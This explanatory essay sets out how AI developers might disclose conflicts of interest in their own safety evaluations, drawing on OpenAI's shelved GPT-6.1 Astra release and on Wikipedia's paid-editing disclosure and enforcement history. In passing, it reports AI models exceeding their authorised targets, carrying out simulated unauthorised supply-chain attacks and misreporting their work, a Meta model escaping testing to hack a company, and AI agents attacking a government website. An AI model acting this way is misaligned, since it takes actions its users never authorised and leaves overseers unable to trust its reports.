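# How AI developers could disclose their stakes in their own safety evaluations

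## What a stake in an evaluation is, and what disclosure is meant to do

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models for danger before releasing them. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a secured network, or tends to do something dangerous, such as acting without its user's permission. Developers publish the results in system cards, the reports released with new models, and they gain or lose depending on the results. Disclosure of interests means stating those gains and losses openly, so that people who rely on a result know its author's stake in it.

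In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. It scrapped the release after internal tests showed that the model fell short of the company's safety standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the bar on staying within what a user had authorised, or on how it reported its work back to the user. The decision was expensive. A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, days before the stock market debut of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. By then OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its own listing until the next year, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

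OpenAI stood to lose by this result and acted on it anyway, which makes the result easier to believe. A company has little reason to invent a failure that stops its own launch. But OpenAI also has a stake in the results that allow a launch, and those are harder for outsiders to interpret. When it launched the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI called it "our most aligned model" and supported the claim with a test it had built itself. On difficult or impossible tasks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran different tests and found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, as Mint reported in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings may be correct, since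 the tests put the models in different situations. But someone who read only the launch announcement couldn't tell how much of the 0% was due to the model and how much to the choice of test.

### Stakes and conflicts of interest

A stake is anything a person or organisation gains or loses depending on how an evaluation turns out. Examples include a launch date, a valuation, a bonus and a researcher's reputation.

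Developers have raised some of these stakes by setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works this way, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. OpenAI uses named levels, and its "critical" level in cybersecurity covers a model that, with the right tools and access, could find new security holes and work out an attack on secure systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol both reached that level, and OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests as a result, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A developer therefore avoids the expense of extra safeguards if its model scores just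 under a threshold rather than just over it. But a high score on hacking tasks also helps sell a model, even though it brings restrictions, and OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as state of the art in cybersecurity.

A conflict of interest arises when a stake could sway a judgment that is supposed to serve others. In medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* separates a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research, from a secondary interest, which is usually money but may be promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. It defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of the secondary interest having too much influence. It regards most secondary interests as legitimate, and concentrates on money because outsiders can count money more easily than ambition. In a safety evaluation, the primary interest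 is an accurate answer about how dangerous the model is.

On this account, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anyone's judgment. OpenAI had one when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and withdrawing the model did not show otherwise. Saying this describes the company's position and does not accuse it of dishonesty. Professionals often still hear an accusation, and the committee answers two of their usual replies.

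People who believe they would never let money affect a decision may still be influenced without noticing, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have been. A safety evaluation involves many small judgments, such as how many attempts to give the model, which tools to let it use, and how to grade a transcript in which it partly succeeds. Each choice may be defensible, but together they may favor one result. Investigating the motive behind each one would be intrusive and slow, and would probably settle nothing.

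The other reply is to ask people to judge the work and ignore the interests behind it, which would be better if they could. But most people affected by a decision lack the means to check it, as the National Academies committee points out, and those who can check it may not finish until after the damage is done.

Developers also face conflicts between duties, which the medical committee would call conflicts of obligation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that failing to build AI deprives humanity of its benefits while building it too fast is reckless. A developer choosing between curing diseases sooner and testing for longer faces such a conflict, and disclosure does little to resolve it. But the duty to deliver benefits and the wish to earn revenue both favour an early release, so a developer can sincerely cite the duty while the prospect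 of revenue also influences the decision.

### Who runs the evaluation

A first-party, or internal, evaluation is one that a developer runs on its own model, and many of the evaluations in developers' system cards are of this kind. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, drew on comments it had collected and concluded that a company's own assessors benefit from their access to the relevant material. It also found that internal evaluation was at the time more mature and robust than independent evaluation. But it warned that companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and it quoted the IEEE, an engineering association, for the view that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". NTIA wanted both kinds of evaluation, with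 the internal one often serving as the starting point for the independent one.

In a second-party evaluation, the developer pays a contractor to test its model. The contractor did not build the model and may have skills the developer lacks, but it has an interest in keeping the developer as a customer. Public accounts do not always make clear which evaluations are second-party. Irregular, a security startup, ran cybersecurity tests on Meta's Muse model in 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. To classify these tests, a reader has to find out whether Meta paid for them.

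Third-party evaluation is done by an outsider with no such tie. AISI does it as a public body. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR did this at Anthropic's invitation. Independence comes in degrees, since an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission for access. Some developers have started to give outsiders more access. Anthropic, for example, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access to systems, staff and documents is comparable to an employee's, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

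### The four parts of a disclosure system

Any system for disclosing conflicts of interest has to specify who must declare, what they must declare, who checks the declaration, and what happens if it is false or missing.

Suppose an employee of a frontier developer grades the transcripts of a biological weapons test and owns shares in the company. If a disclosure rule binds only the company, she doesn't have to disclose her shares. If it also binds her but covers only payments for this evaluation, she can truthfully report none. If it covers shares, someone has to check her answer against ownership records, and her manager, who probably owns shares too, is a poor choice. Even if all of this is in place, she could still leave the shares out, and if doing so has no consequence for her or for the standing of the result, disclosure depends on her goodwill.

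A strong disclosure rule on one point does not make up for a gap on another. A long, detailed disclosure form that nobody checks may even do harm, because readers can mistake its length for evidence of care.

### What a declaration is for

The most familiar purpose of a declaration is to let readers discount the result. Suppose, for example, that half of all models are safe, and that a disinterested tester passes 90% of the safe ones and mistakenly passes 20% of the unsafe ones. A model that passes then has an 82% chance of being safe (0.90 divided by the sum of 0.90 and 0.20). If a tester with a stake also passes 90% of the safe models but passes 60% of the unsafe ones, the chance falls to 60% (0.90 divided by 1.50). A reader who learns of the stake knows to lower the 82% estimate, but not by how much. That depends on how often the tester passes unsafe models, which no declaration states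 and the tester may not know.

Even the direction of the discount can be uncertain. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's rise proves little, because share prices move for many reasons, but it would be rash to assume that caution always costs a listed developer money.

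Declarations can also direct scrutiny. Government testers, auditors and journalists cannot repeat every evaluation, but a list of stakes lets them start where the evaluator had most to lose. They can do this without estimating the bias, but they need something to inspect, which they often lack. In April 2026, everybody knew to look at the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but even AISI, the best-placed outsider, could not see enough to verify their final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

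A third purpose of disclosure is to discourage conflicts of interest before an evaluation begins. People who know they will have to publish a conflict may choose to avoid it. A grader may sell her shares, for example, or a contractor may turn down a consulting fee. Those who cannot shed a stake can recuse themselves from the evaluation. These options work for individuals and contractors but hardly for a developer as a whole, which cannot give up its interest in its own product and would have to hand its model and records to somebody else if it stood aside. For the company itself, a declaration is therefore useful almost entirely for discounting and scrutiny.

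BSA, a software trade group, told NTIA that companies required to publish their internal assessments would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. This is a serious objection to publishing results but a much weaker one to publishing stakes, because disclosing shareholdings and bonus terms gives a tester no reason to test less carefully.

### Why a true declaration does not make a result true

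Whether a declaration is true and complete is a separate question from whether the declared interest has distorted the result. A tester can hide a stake and still report an accurate number, or declare everything and still run a bad test for reasons unrelated to money. A declaration of interests would not have caught the "misconfiguration" in Irregular's testing that, according to Meta, let its Muse model reach the internet and hack another company.

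The history of the oil industry shows how little knowing about a stake can achieve on its own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recounts that ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, in line with academic projections, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, published a booklet that played down the risks of climate change, six months after a Stanford engineer had told its task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". People already knew that oil companies profit from oil, and the internal measurements were sound. The distortion arose between the findings and the public statements, and readers could not detect it just by knowing about the stake.

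AI developers have the same opportunity to choose what they report. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. She is right, and the point holds even for an entirely honest author, who can leave things out without saying anything false.

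### Why compare AI developers with an encyclopedia

Wikipedia has had a similar problem for years. Companies and public figures pay people to edit articles about them, and the site requires these editors to declare that they are paid. The declaration comes from the interested party, as it would from an AI developer. The volunteers who run the site cannot demand bank statements or force an anonymous editor to give a name, and outside evaluators who depend on a developer's cooperation are not much better placed. But Wikipedia keeps a public record of past versions of each article, along with the account or address behind each change, so anyone can compare what an editor has declared with what the editor has done.

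The comparison is weaker for evidence, because a safety evaluation can be harder to check than a paid edit. A reader who distrusts a paid edit can check the source it cites, and if the source doesn't support the edit, it matters little who wrote it. A reader of a safety evaluation may get only a percentage and a description of the test, while the transcripts stay inside the company. Bommasani and colleagues observe that frontier developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Outsiders who have only traces to work from must be more tentative. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website in September 2026, the research lab Transluce said the tactics matched those of agents it had previously linked to OpenAI, but it would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, according to KTVU.

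Paid editors and frontier developers also differ in what they keep hidden. A paid editor works publicly under a username, but volunteers have to discover the editor's stake. A frontier developer's main stake is obvious from the start. Details such as who on the testing team holds shares or what a missed launch date would cost are less public, and the evidence behind the result is the hardest to obtain.

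## How Wikipedia editors declare paid work

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has required editors since 16 June 2014 to disclose any contribution for which they receive or expect to receive compensation. The 2014 wording, reprinted in *News and notes* (2014) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, required disclosure of "your employer, client, and affiliation". Editors can disclose this in any one of three places: their user page, which is the account's public profile; the talk page, where volunteers discuss the article; or the edit summary, the short note an editor can attach when saving a change.

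### What the declaration names

Suppose Harrow Foods, a cereal maker, hires Fairlead, a public relations agency, to improve the Wikipedia article about Harrow Foods. Fairlead gives the job to Mara, a freelance writer who also works one day a week for a trade association of cereal makers. Fairlead is her employer, because the employer is whoever pays the editor. Harrow Foods is her client, because Fairlead pays her on its behalf. The trade association is an affiliation, which means another tie that bears on the work.

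Volunteers can use the client's name to decide which articles to watch, and the agency's name to connect Mara with other accounts that work for Fairlead. The association's name would explain why she also takes an interest in the article on sugar taxes. Many declarations are simpler. In 2022, according to the talk page of Wikipedia's WikiProject Edit requests, an employee of the software company Diligent Corporation asked for updates to the articles about the company and its chief executive. The employee named Diligent as the employer, and it was also the client.

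The Wikimedia Foundation's current *Terms of Use* require paid editors to disclose "each and any employer, client, intended beneficiary and affiliation". The added term, "intended beneficiary", seems meant for cases where the person who gains is not the one who pays. For example, if Harrow Foods paid for a flattering article about its founder, the founder would be the intended beneficiary.

Editors can leave out the amount and type of their compensation, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure*. A reader of Mara's declaration therefore learns that she has a stake and who is behind it, but cannot tell whether she earned $50 or $50,000.

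### What counts as payment

Compensation means an exchange of money, goods or services, so a free stay counts if a hotel offers it in return for an article. The rule covers comments on talk pages as well as changes to articles.

Employees have to disclose only if their employer pays them for the edits themselves, so a salary alone doesn't trigger the rule. In the FAQ's example, a professor has to disclose if her university pays her to write about it on Wikipedia, but not if it pays her to teach and do research and merely encourages her to contribute. The same applies to museum staff. This keeps the rule narrow enough for academics to accept, but it leaves a gap, because an employee may want to please an employer who never asked for the edits.

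The rule does not cover unpaid interests. Someone who writes about a spouse, a political campaign or an opponent in a lawsuit has a conflict of interest but no compensation to declare. An investor who improves a company's article without being paid also has nothing to declare, even though the investor may gain more than Mara does.

Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline applies to any outside relationship close enough to undermine an editor's duty to the encyclopedia. Editors have to judge for themselves how close is too close, and they do not always agree. In November 2025, Wikipedia's conflict of interest noticeboard discussed an author who edited under his real name and had worked on another writer's biography. The other writer had supplied a promotional quote for one of the author's books, and the author had thanked him or her in print. The author replied that the quote was eight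 years old, that he had since left journalism, and that he had nothing to gain. The other editors concluded that he had a conflict. Nobody disputed the facts, so a fuller declaration would not have settled the disagreement.

### A binding rule and a strong recommendation

The terms of use bind everyone who uses the site, and the Foundation reserves the right to block accounts or take legal action over violations. The English Wikipedia's volunteers wrote the conflict of interest guideline, which they describe as a standard that editors should try to follow, with occasional exceptions. It repeats the Foundation's disclosure requirement for paid editors, and its April 2024 version also strongly discourages them from changing affected articles directly. They can propose changes on the talk page instead, and they should send new articles through Articles for Creation, where volunteers review a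 draft before it becomes an article.

The terms call for one statement in one place, but under the guideline, paid editors should identify themselves on their user page, on the affected talk pages and whenever they discuss the topic.

If Mara declares her client on her user page and then rewrites the Harrow Foods article herself, she has met the Foundation's disclosure requirement but ignored the volunteers' advice. Her declaration does not exempt the text from Wikipedia's standards of neutrality and sourcing. The guideline allows people to fix an obvious error or a defamatory statement about themselves without waiting for a reviewer.

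Wikipedia's volunteer editors understand a conflict of interest much as the National Academies committee does in medicine, and they add that bias often exists without one.

### One request from declaration to archive

Suppose instead that Mara follows the guideline. Harrow Foods wants a new paragraph about its factories and a shorter account of a product recall.

She first names Fairlead, Harrow Foods and the trade association on her user page. The guideline also expects her to list her paid contributions there and link to any outside accounts through which she sells editing. Anyone can compare her list with the public record of her edits, but they can't confirm from the site that Fairlead is the one paying her or that she has no other accounts.

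Mara, or another editor on her behalf, then posts a notice at the top of the article's talk page with her username, employer and client. Readers can now learn that someone working for Harrow Foods is involved with the article, but only if they open the talk page. According to the guideline, a Munich court ruled in 2012 that readers cannot be expected to look there for a company's disclosures, and it treated edits meant to influence customers as covert advertising. A notice in the article itself would reach more readers, but most projects probably forbid one. If the law requires such a notice and the project's rules forbid it, the Foundation says the editor may not make the edit.

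Next, Mara posts her proposed text at the bottom of the talk page, with its sources and her reasons. She marks it with a template, a standard tag that adds the request to a public list for volunteers. Under the guideline, she should point out anything contentious, including the removal of negative text, so she has to draw attention to the recall. Anyone can compare her wording with the sources and the existing article. They can also see what Harrow Foods wanted, even if the volunteers refuse all of it.

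A volunteer without a stake in the article now reviews the request. Paid editors must not review articles they are paid to work on. Under the guideline, the reviewer should look for promotional language, weak sources, and detail that might bury something unfavorable. The reviewer should also search for independent sources instead of relying on the ones the paid editor supplied. This search is the main protection against omission. If Mara has left out a second recall, the reviewer may find it in a newspaper. A reader of a developer's system card has no comparable place to look for an unfavorable test the developer left out.

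If the reviewer accepts the text, the edit summary has to include Mara's name, a statement that the contribution is paid, and a link to her request. Someone who later wonders about a sentence on the factories can trace it to her and then to Harrow Foods. If the reviewer refuses, they usually explain why below the request, so others can judge whether the refusal was fair.

Either way, the exchange stays in the page's history. The guideline recommends linking to a fixed version of the talk page, because volunteers move old discussions into archives, which breaks ordinary links. Deleting an adequate disclosure of paid work violates the current terms.

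A dispute from November 2025 suggests how such a record can be useful. An employee of Minus33, a clothing company, had declared the connection and was drafting an article about its parent company, L.W. Packard. A volunteer complained on the conflict of interest noticeboard that Wikipedia had deleted four earlier articles about Minus33, two of them in 2014, and suspected another attempt to get the company into Wikipedia. The volunteer also found it suspicious that a newspaper had clarified an article cited in the draft, apparently after someone contacted it. Another editor, Andy Mabbett, saw nothing to act on. He answered that Wikipedia tells people to take errors up with the publisher, and that the employee denied knowing about the earlier articles and nobody had solid evidence to the contrary.

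The declaration and the deletion records let a stranger raise the question within days, but they didn't show whether the company had done anything wrong. The volunteer and the employee still disagreed about the company's history, and that disagreement had to be settled from sources.

### The wait for a volunteer

The procedure depends on unpaid labor. According to Wikipedia's guide to effective COI edit requests, anyone who makes a request is asking a volunteer to spend time reviewing, making and discussing the edit. Paid editors can spend time on long arguments more easily than volunteers can, and the conflict of interest guideline warns that some may be collecting talk-page posts to justify their fees. The guideline says volunteers don't have to take part in long or repetitive discussions with paid editors.

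Reviewers are scarce. In April 2022, a volunteer joining Wikipedia's WikiProject Edit requests counted 156 outstanding requests, some dating from 2021. The count may include requests from people without a conflict of interest, so it only roughly indicates how long a paid editor waits. Another volunteer said they would not handle conflict-of-interest requests. In October 2022, a declared editor wrote on the project's talk page that a request had been pending since July and called the silence "discouraging".

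New articles are harder to get approved. Wikify's *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC* examined a sample of drafts sent to Articles for Creation and found that reviewers approved 48% of those on arts and culture, 15% of those on business and 6% of those on technology companies. Reviewers most often objected that the subject was not notable enough for an article. Unpaid authors use the same process, so these figures do not show how declared paid drafts fare, but they suggest why a company might be tempted to avoid review. An editor who conceals the payment can publish immediately instead of waiting for a reviewer.

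### Why disclosure instead of a ban

The English Wikipedia first considered stricter rules. In November 2013, its volunteers debated and rejected three proposals on paid editing, including one called "No paid advocacy", according to the record kept with Wikipedia's conflict of interest limit proposal (2013). By then, volunteers had had to remove several hundred promotional articles produced by paid editors, according to the social media blog of QUT, an Australian university.

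The Foundation proposed its disclosure rule three months later. In the proposal's introduction, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *A Proposed Amendment to Wikimedia Terms of Use Regarding Undisclosed Paid Editing* (2014), it objected to editors hiding that they worked for a paying client and reported that many people wanted editors with a possible conflict of interest to work openly with others. When the rule took effect that June, the Foundation explained that it would show well-meaning editors how to continue, help volunteers find edits that needed more scrutiny, and make existing rules easier to enforce (infoDOCKET, *Changes at Wikimedia*).

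A ban on all paid editing would have excluded people the Foundation wanted to keep. Universities, libraries and museums sometimes pay for contributions, and the Foundation says many of these contributors have improved the projects. A ban on only promotional work would have required someone to judge the purpose of each edit. Whether anybody paid for the edit is a simpler question, although the answer may be hard to get.

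*From the archives* (Smallbones and Forsyth, 2019) republished a February 2014 debate in which Smallbones supported the amendment under the heading "no commercial editing" and Pete Forsyth opposed it. QUT reported that some critics thought paid contributions could never be neutral, while others found compulsory disclosure intrusive. The Signpost raised concerns about the rule's breadth and predicted that the Foundation would enforce it selectively to avoid catching well-meaning editors.

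Sven Manguard, a volunteer, conceded that the requirement was "almost entirely unenforceable", because it relied on people with little incentive to cooperate. He compared it to a deadbolt, which won't stop a determined burglar from breaking a window. But he thought it better for the more honest editors to declare their conflicts than for nobody to do so. This is also a good argument against a ban, because volunteers would find concealed payments just as hard to detect, and honest paid editors would have no permitted way to come forward.

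### The Wikimedia Commons exception

Manguard was writing in a debate about whether one project should drop the requirement. The terms let each Wikimedia project replace the disclosure rule with its own policy if its community agrees. On Wikimedia Commons, the shared library of images and other media, a volunteer proposed an exemption on 16 June 2014, the day the rule took effect, and another closed the discussion eight days later with clear support for the exemption. The resulting policy, Wikimedia Commons' *Alternative paid contribution disclosure policy* (2014), states only that the community "does not require any disclosure of paid contributions from its contributors".

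Supporters argued that the Foundation had written the rule for a problem on Wikipedia. Commons does not require its content to be neutral, and welcomes original work. Paid contributors, many of them professional photographers, had already supplied tens of thousands of files and often identified themselves in the descriptions. One supporter expected the rule to create a lot of maintenance work and lead to harassment. A participant recalled that the Foundation's general counsel had earlier said projects could not simply abolish disclosure, but the Foundation's staff confirmed that projects now could.

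Mike Peel objected to the exemption because he wanted one simple rule for all projects. Manguard, who also objected, agreed that museums releasing images did not need to declare themselves separately, since each file's description already credits its source. But Commons editors also debate policy, including which copyrighted files the site may keep, and he wanted to know if anyone in those debates worked for an organization that stood to gain. Forsyth, who supported the exemption, thought disclosure in policy debates deserved another look later, but the adopted text does not distinguish those debates from image releases.

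Manguard had the better argument on this point. A viewer can judge whether a photograph shows a factory clearly without knowing who paid for it, but someone following a copyright debate relies on the participants to present the law and the facts fairly, and would want to know who pays them. A safety evaluation is closer to the copyright debate, because its readers also rely on judgments they cannot see.

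Besides Commons, only Wikispecies, MediaWiki and the Russian Wikibooks had relaxed the disclosure rule as of February 2019, according to Wikimedia Commons' *Paid contribution disclosure policy*. The French, Russian and Italian Wikipedias had their own policies, which still required disclosure.

### The 2023 revision

The Wikimedia Foundation revised the terms after a public consultation, and the new version took effect on 7 June 2023, as The Signpost's *News and notes* (2023) reported. In December 2025 the Foundation still listed that revision as the latest.

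The revision added the intended beneficiary to the required disclosures and extended the rule to advertisements. Anyone who publicly offers paid Wikipedia editing on another site must list in the advertisement every account they have used or will use for the work. The terms now also prohibit paid editing while logged out when that makes adequate disclosure practically impossible.

The largest change is in enforcement, where the Foundation can now choose to take anyone who breaks the disclosure rule to binding mediation. The session lasts half a day or a full day, and the mediator decides whatever the parties fail to settle. The editor or company must hand over documents about its undisclosed paid editing, including those that identify the accounts it used, the articles it affected and the clients who paid. Volunteers don't have these records when they read a declaration such as Mara's.

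During the consultation, a Foundation lawyer said the Foundation sent letters every week to companies selling undisclosed editing, but could only stop those that ignored them by filing an expensive lawsuit. An editor named Bilby doubted that new wording would help, because the English Wikipedia had adopted a similar advertising rule in November 2020 and only one of the 285 accounts Bilby knew of on the freelance site Upwork had disclosed its Wikipedia username, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Talk:Terms of use*.

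## How undeclared interests are found on shared platforms

Suppose Mara declares nothing. She opens a new account, writes a flattering article about Harrow Foods and publishes it herself. To expose her, volunteers have to notice the article, work out which other accounts she uses, and connect those accounts to somebody who pays her. They can often do the first two using Wikipedia's own records. Proof of payment is harder to find and usually comes from outside the site.

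### From a suspicious article to a group of accounts

In August 2012 a volunteer called DocTree joined a discussion on whether to delete the Wikipedia article about CyberSafe, an English encryption company. The article looked well sourced because it cited several news outlets. Owens reports in *The battle to destroy Wikipedia's biggest sockpuppet army* that when DocTree opened the links, the stories were about internet security in general and none of them really dealt with CyberSafe.

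Several accounts then defended the article with arguments so similar that one person might have written them all. Their editing histories were either empty or full of edits to articles about other small companies. DocTree reported five of them as suspected sockpuppets, accounts that one person runs while pretending to be several people.

He needed no special access for this, because anyone can view an account's history. Investigators who followed up found more habits the accounts shared. They cited websites that anyone can contribute to, including CNN's iReport, which a hasty reader could mistake for CNN's own reporting. They also edited the same articles, often simultaneously, without ever discussing them. DocTree found this odd, since people who work on an article together nearly always disagree about something.

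The next step is a technical check by a small group of vetted volunteers with access to a tool called CheckUser. It shows an account's internet address and details such as its browser and operating system. The volunteers use this to judge whether several accounts were used on the same computer, and they rate their finding from "confirmed" through "likely" to "inconclusive".

A confirmed match links the accounts but does not show that anyone paid for the edits. The check can also miss an agency that hires separate people with their own computers. An older version of Wikipedia's sock puppetry policy also forbids persuading friends or colleagues to open accounts and take one side of a dispute. Volunteers have to recognize this abuse from behavior, because the accounts may share no technical details.

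Software can do some of the searching. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) cites earlier research on detecting undisclosed paid editing. A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases, can flag more innocent articles than paid ones when paid work is rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 new articles are concealed paid work, and that a classifier flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would flag 18 paid articles and 49 innocent ones. Volunteers could read 67 articles instead of 1,000, but they couldn't block anyone based on a flag alone. A classifier trained on known offenders is also likely to be best at finding editors who resemble them, and may miss those who have never made the usual mistakes.

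### Noticeboards and outside evidence

Volunteers bring their suspicions to public noticeboards, as in the dispute over Minus33, where others can add evidence or object to it. Some reports concern work that nobody has done yet. The Signpost's *Paid editing*, an essay by Wikipedia volunteers, advises editors who receive an offer of secret work to turn it down and report it, both to administrators and on the talk page of the article concerned. (Administrators are volunteers with the power to block accounts and delete pages.)

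Evidence from outside Wikipedia can show that an edit was paid for. People who sell edits advertise for customers, and volunteers can see the advertisements too. Bilby's count of Upwork accounts came from this kind of search. In 2020 two administrators of the French Wikipedia posed as customers and asked public relations firms for examples of past work. The firms' answers led them to the articles they had worked on. The Signpost reported that French volunteers shut down more than 200 accounts. The volunteers believed that 80 belonged to several firms specialising in Wikipedia and that the other 120 or so were probably run from companies' own press offices.

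Deceiving the firms worked because sellers have to prove their skill to customers by listing their concealed edits. It would not have worked on a press office that edits only its own company's article and has nothing to sell. The volunteers described those 120 accounts only as likely cases.

People who don't edit Wikipedia can also help look for undeclared interests. A Reddit user spotted undeclared edits to the article on the telephone company Vonage. In *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, Mantzarlis (2026) recommends the site's public investigations to journalists and researchers as a source of leads.

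### Wiki-PR

DocTree's report on five accounts grew into one of the largest investigations in Wikipedia's history. It ran until September 2013, and more than 50 people contributed to the page collecting the evidence. Volunteers confirmed 323 sockpuppets and suspected another 84. The oldest account, Morning277, had been active since November 2008, almost four years before DocTree opened those links, and had made more than 6,000 edits. One administrator, Dennis Brown, spent 12 hours in one day checking, tagging and blocking 199 accounts, and thought he was at best a quarter of the way through.

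None of this showed who was paying for the edits. Owens found out by emailing a few dozen companies whose articles volunteers had deleted. Four answered on condition of anonymity, and all said they had hired Wiki-PR, a Texas company that openly advertised a network of Wikipedia editors and administrators. They had paid between $500 and $1,000 for an article, plus $50 a month to have it watched and restored if anyone deleted it. They said they had not known the firm was breaking Wikipedia's rules.

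Four clients are enough to show that Wiki-PR sold concealed editing, but not to attribute all 323 accounts to it. In November 2013 the International Business Times reported that Morning277 itself might not belong to the company. Jordan French, Wiki-PR's chief executive, said that the company paid hundreds of other editors and that they were real people. Even if true, this answered only the charge of sockpuppetry, because real people paid in secret would still have had a conflict of interest to declare.

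Volunteers deleted hundreds of articles and, on 25 October 2013, banned Wiki-PR and its employees, contractors and owners. The Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter the next month, and the Foundation introduced its disclosure rule in June 2014. Wiki-PR's founders also ran Status Labs, which continued to edit clients' articles after the ban, according to former employees. Wiki-PR was still advertising on its website in June 2025.

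### Orangemoody

On 31 August 2015 the English Wikipedia announced that it had blocked 381 accounts after an investigation of about two months. It named the case Orangemoody after the first account identified. The Signpost's *Massive paid editing network unearthed on the English Wikipedia* (2015) called this the largest paid-editing bust ever, which is true if the comparison with the Wiki-PR case counts only that case's confirmed accounts.

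The people behind Orangemoody practised extortion as well as concealment. They searched Wikipedia for articles that administrators had deleted and drafts that reviewers had rejected, often for being too promotional. They then contacted the businesses and individuals concerned, sometimes posing as administrators, and offered to publish the article for a fee. After publication, they offered to protect it from vandalism and deletion for about $30 a month, according to Splinter's *Wikipedia editors just banned 381 accounts over a huge fraud*. They may have arranged some of the deletions themselves.

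The victims included businesses that had first submitted their drafts for review, as Wikipedia asks paid editors to do. The site's openness helps volunteers find concealed editors, but because rejected drafts stay in public view, the swindlers could also use them to find customers who wanted an article and couldn't get one.

*Wikipedia blocks 381 user accounts for dishonest editing* (TechCentral.ie, 2015) reported that the Wikimedia Foundation attributed the accounts to one coordinated group because their edits were so similar. Volunteers deleted 210 articles the group had created, and one volunteer had to build a bot, a program that edits automatically, for the cleanup. The accounts had made these edits between April and early August 2015, although there were signs that the scheme was much older. Wikipedia's page *Long-term abuse/Orangemoody* dates the group's activity from February 2012,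 lists the case as active, and gives instructions for reporting new accounts.

### Portland Communications

A case from January 2026 involved fewer accounts than these networks but richer clients. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, revealed that Portland Communications, a prominent London public relations firm, had hired middlemen to alter Wikipedia articles without disclosing it. The clients included the state of Qatar, one of Libya's rival governments and a failing billion-dollar philanthropy project. Middlemen make it much harder to trace the money, because a volunteer who catches the editor may learn nothing about Portland or its clients.

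Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher there, as saying that people easily spot blatant changes, while small ones make a story credible because hardly anyone notices them. For example, an editor who moves a scandal from the opening of an article to the ninth paragraph leaves no false sentence for a reader to find.

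Elon Musk later endorsed a post on X, his social network, claiming that the investigation had exposed Wikipedia as corrupt to its core. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* called this a complete distortion and said its reporters had found how difficult it was for rule-breakers to make paid edits. The Bureau is a better authority on its own findings than Musk, but its reporters could judge only the attempts they knew about, which would not include successful edits that nobody had noticed.

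### What happens to those who are caught

Administrators can block every account in a group and ban the person behind it from returning under any name. A block alone does little to a professional, who can open another account for free. Deleting the page hurts more, because the client loses what it paid for. Wiki-PR promised to restore one client's page within five to ten days but had not done so two months later.

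Publicity can also damage the client. In her statement on Wiki-PR, Sue Gardner, then head of the Wikimedia Foundation, warned companies that unethical editing could seriously harm their reputations. The Foundation reserves lawyers' letters and, since 2023, binding mediation for cases that blocks and deletions don't stop.

Volunteers can block accounts on circumstantial evidence, so some blocks will fall on innocent people. The user behind one account accused in the Wiki-PR investigation protested that he was a lawyer and engineer, new to Wikipedia, and that the evidence was in his favor. The investigators didn't believe him, but a real newcomer interested in small technology companies would have had trouble proving them wrong.

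### The ban on revealing identities

Wikipedia forbids its editors to reveal one another's real identities, a practice they call outing. The rule protects paid editors too. A volunteer who discovers on a networking site that a suspicious account belongs to a company's marketing manager generally can't post this on a noticeboard, even though it would settle whether the account has an undeclared interest.

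Volunteers have good reasons to want this protection. Saudi Arabia arrested two contributors to the Arabic Wikipedia in 2020, and its courts sentenced one to 32 years in prison and the other to eight. Most editors risk far less, but someone who removes advertising from articles about a wealthy businessman may still not want him to know where they live.

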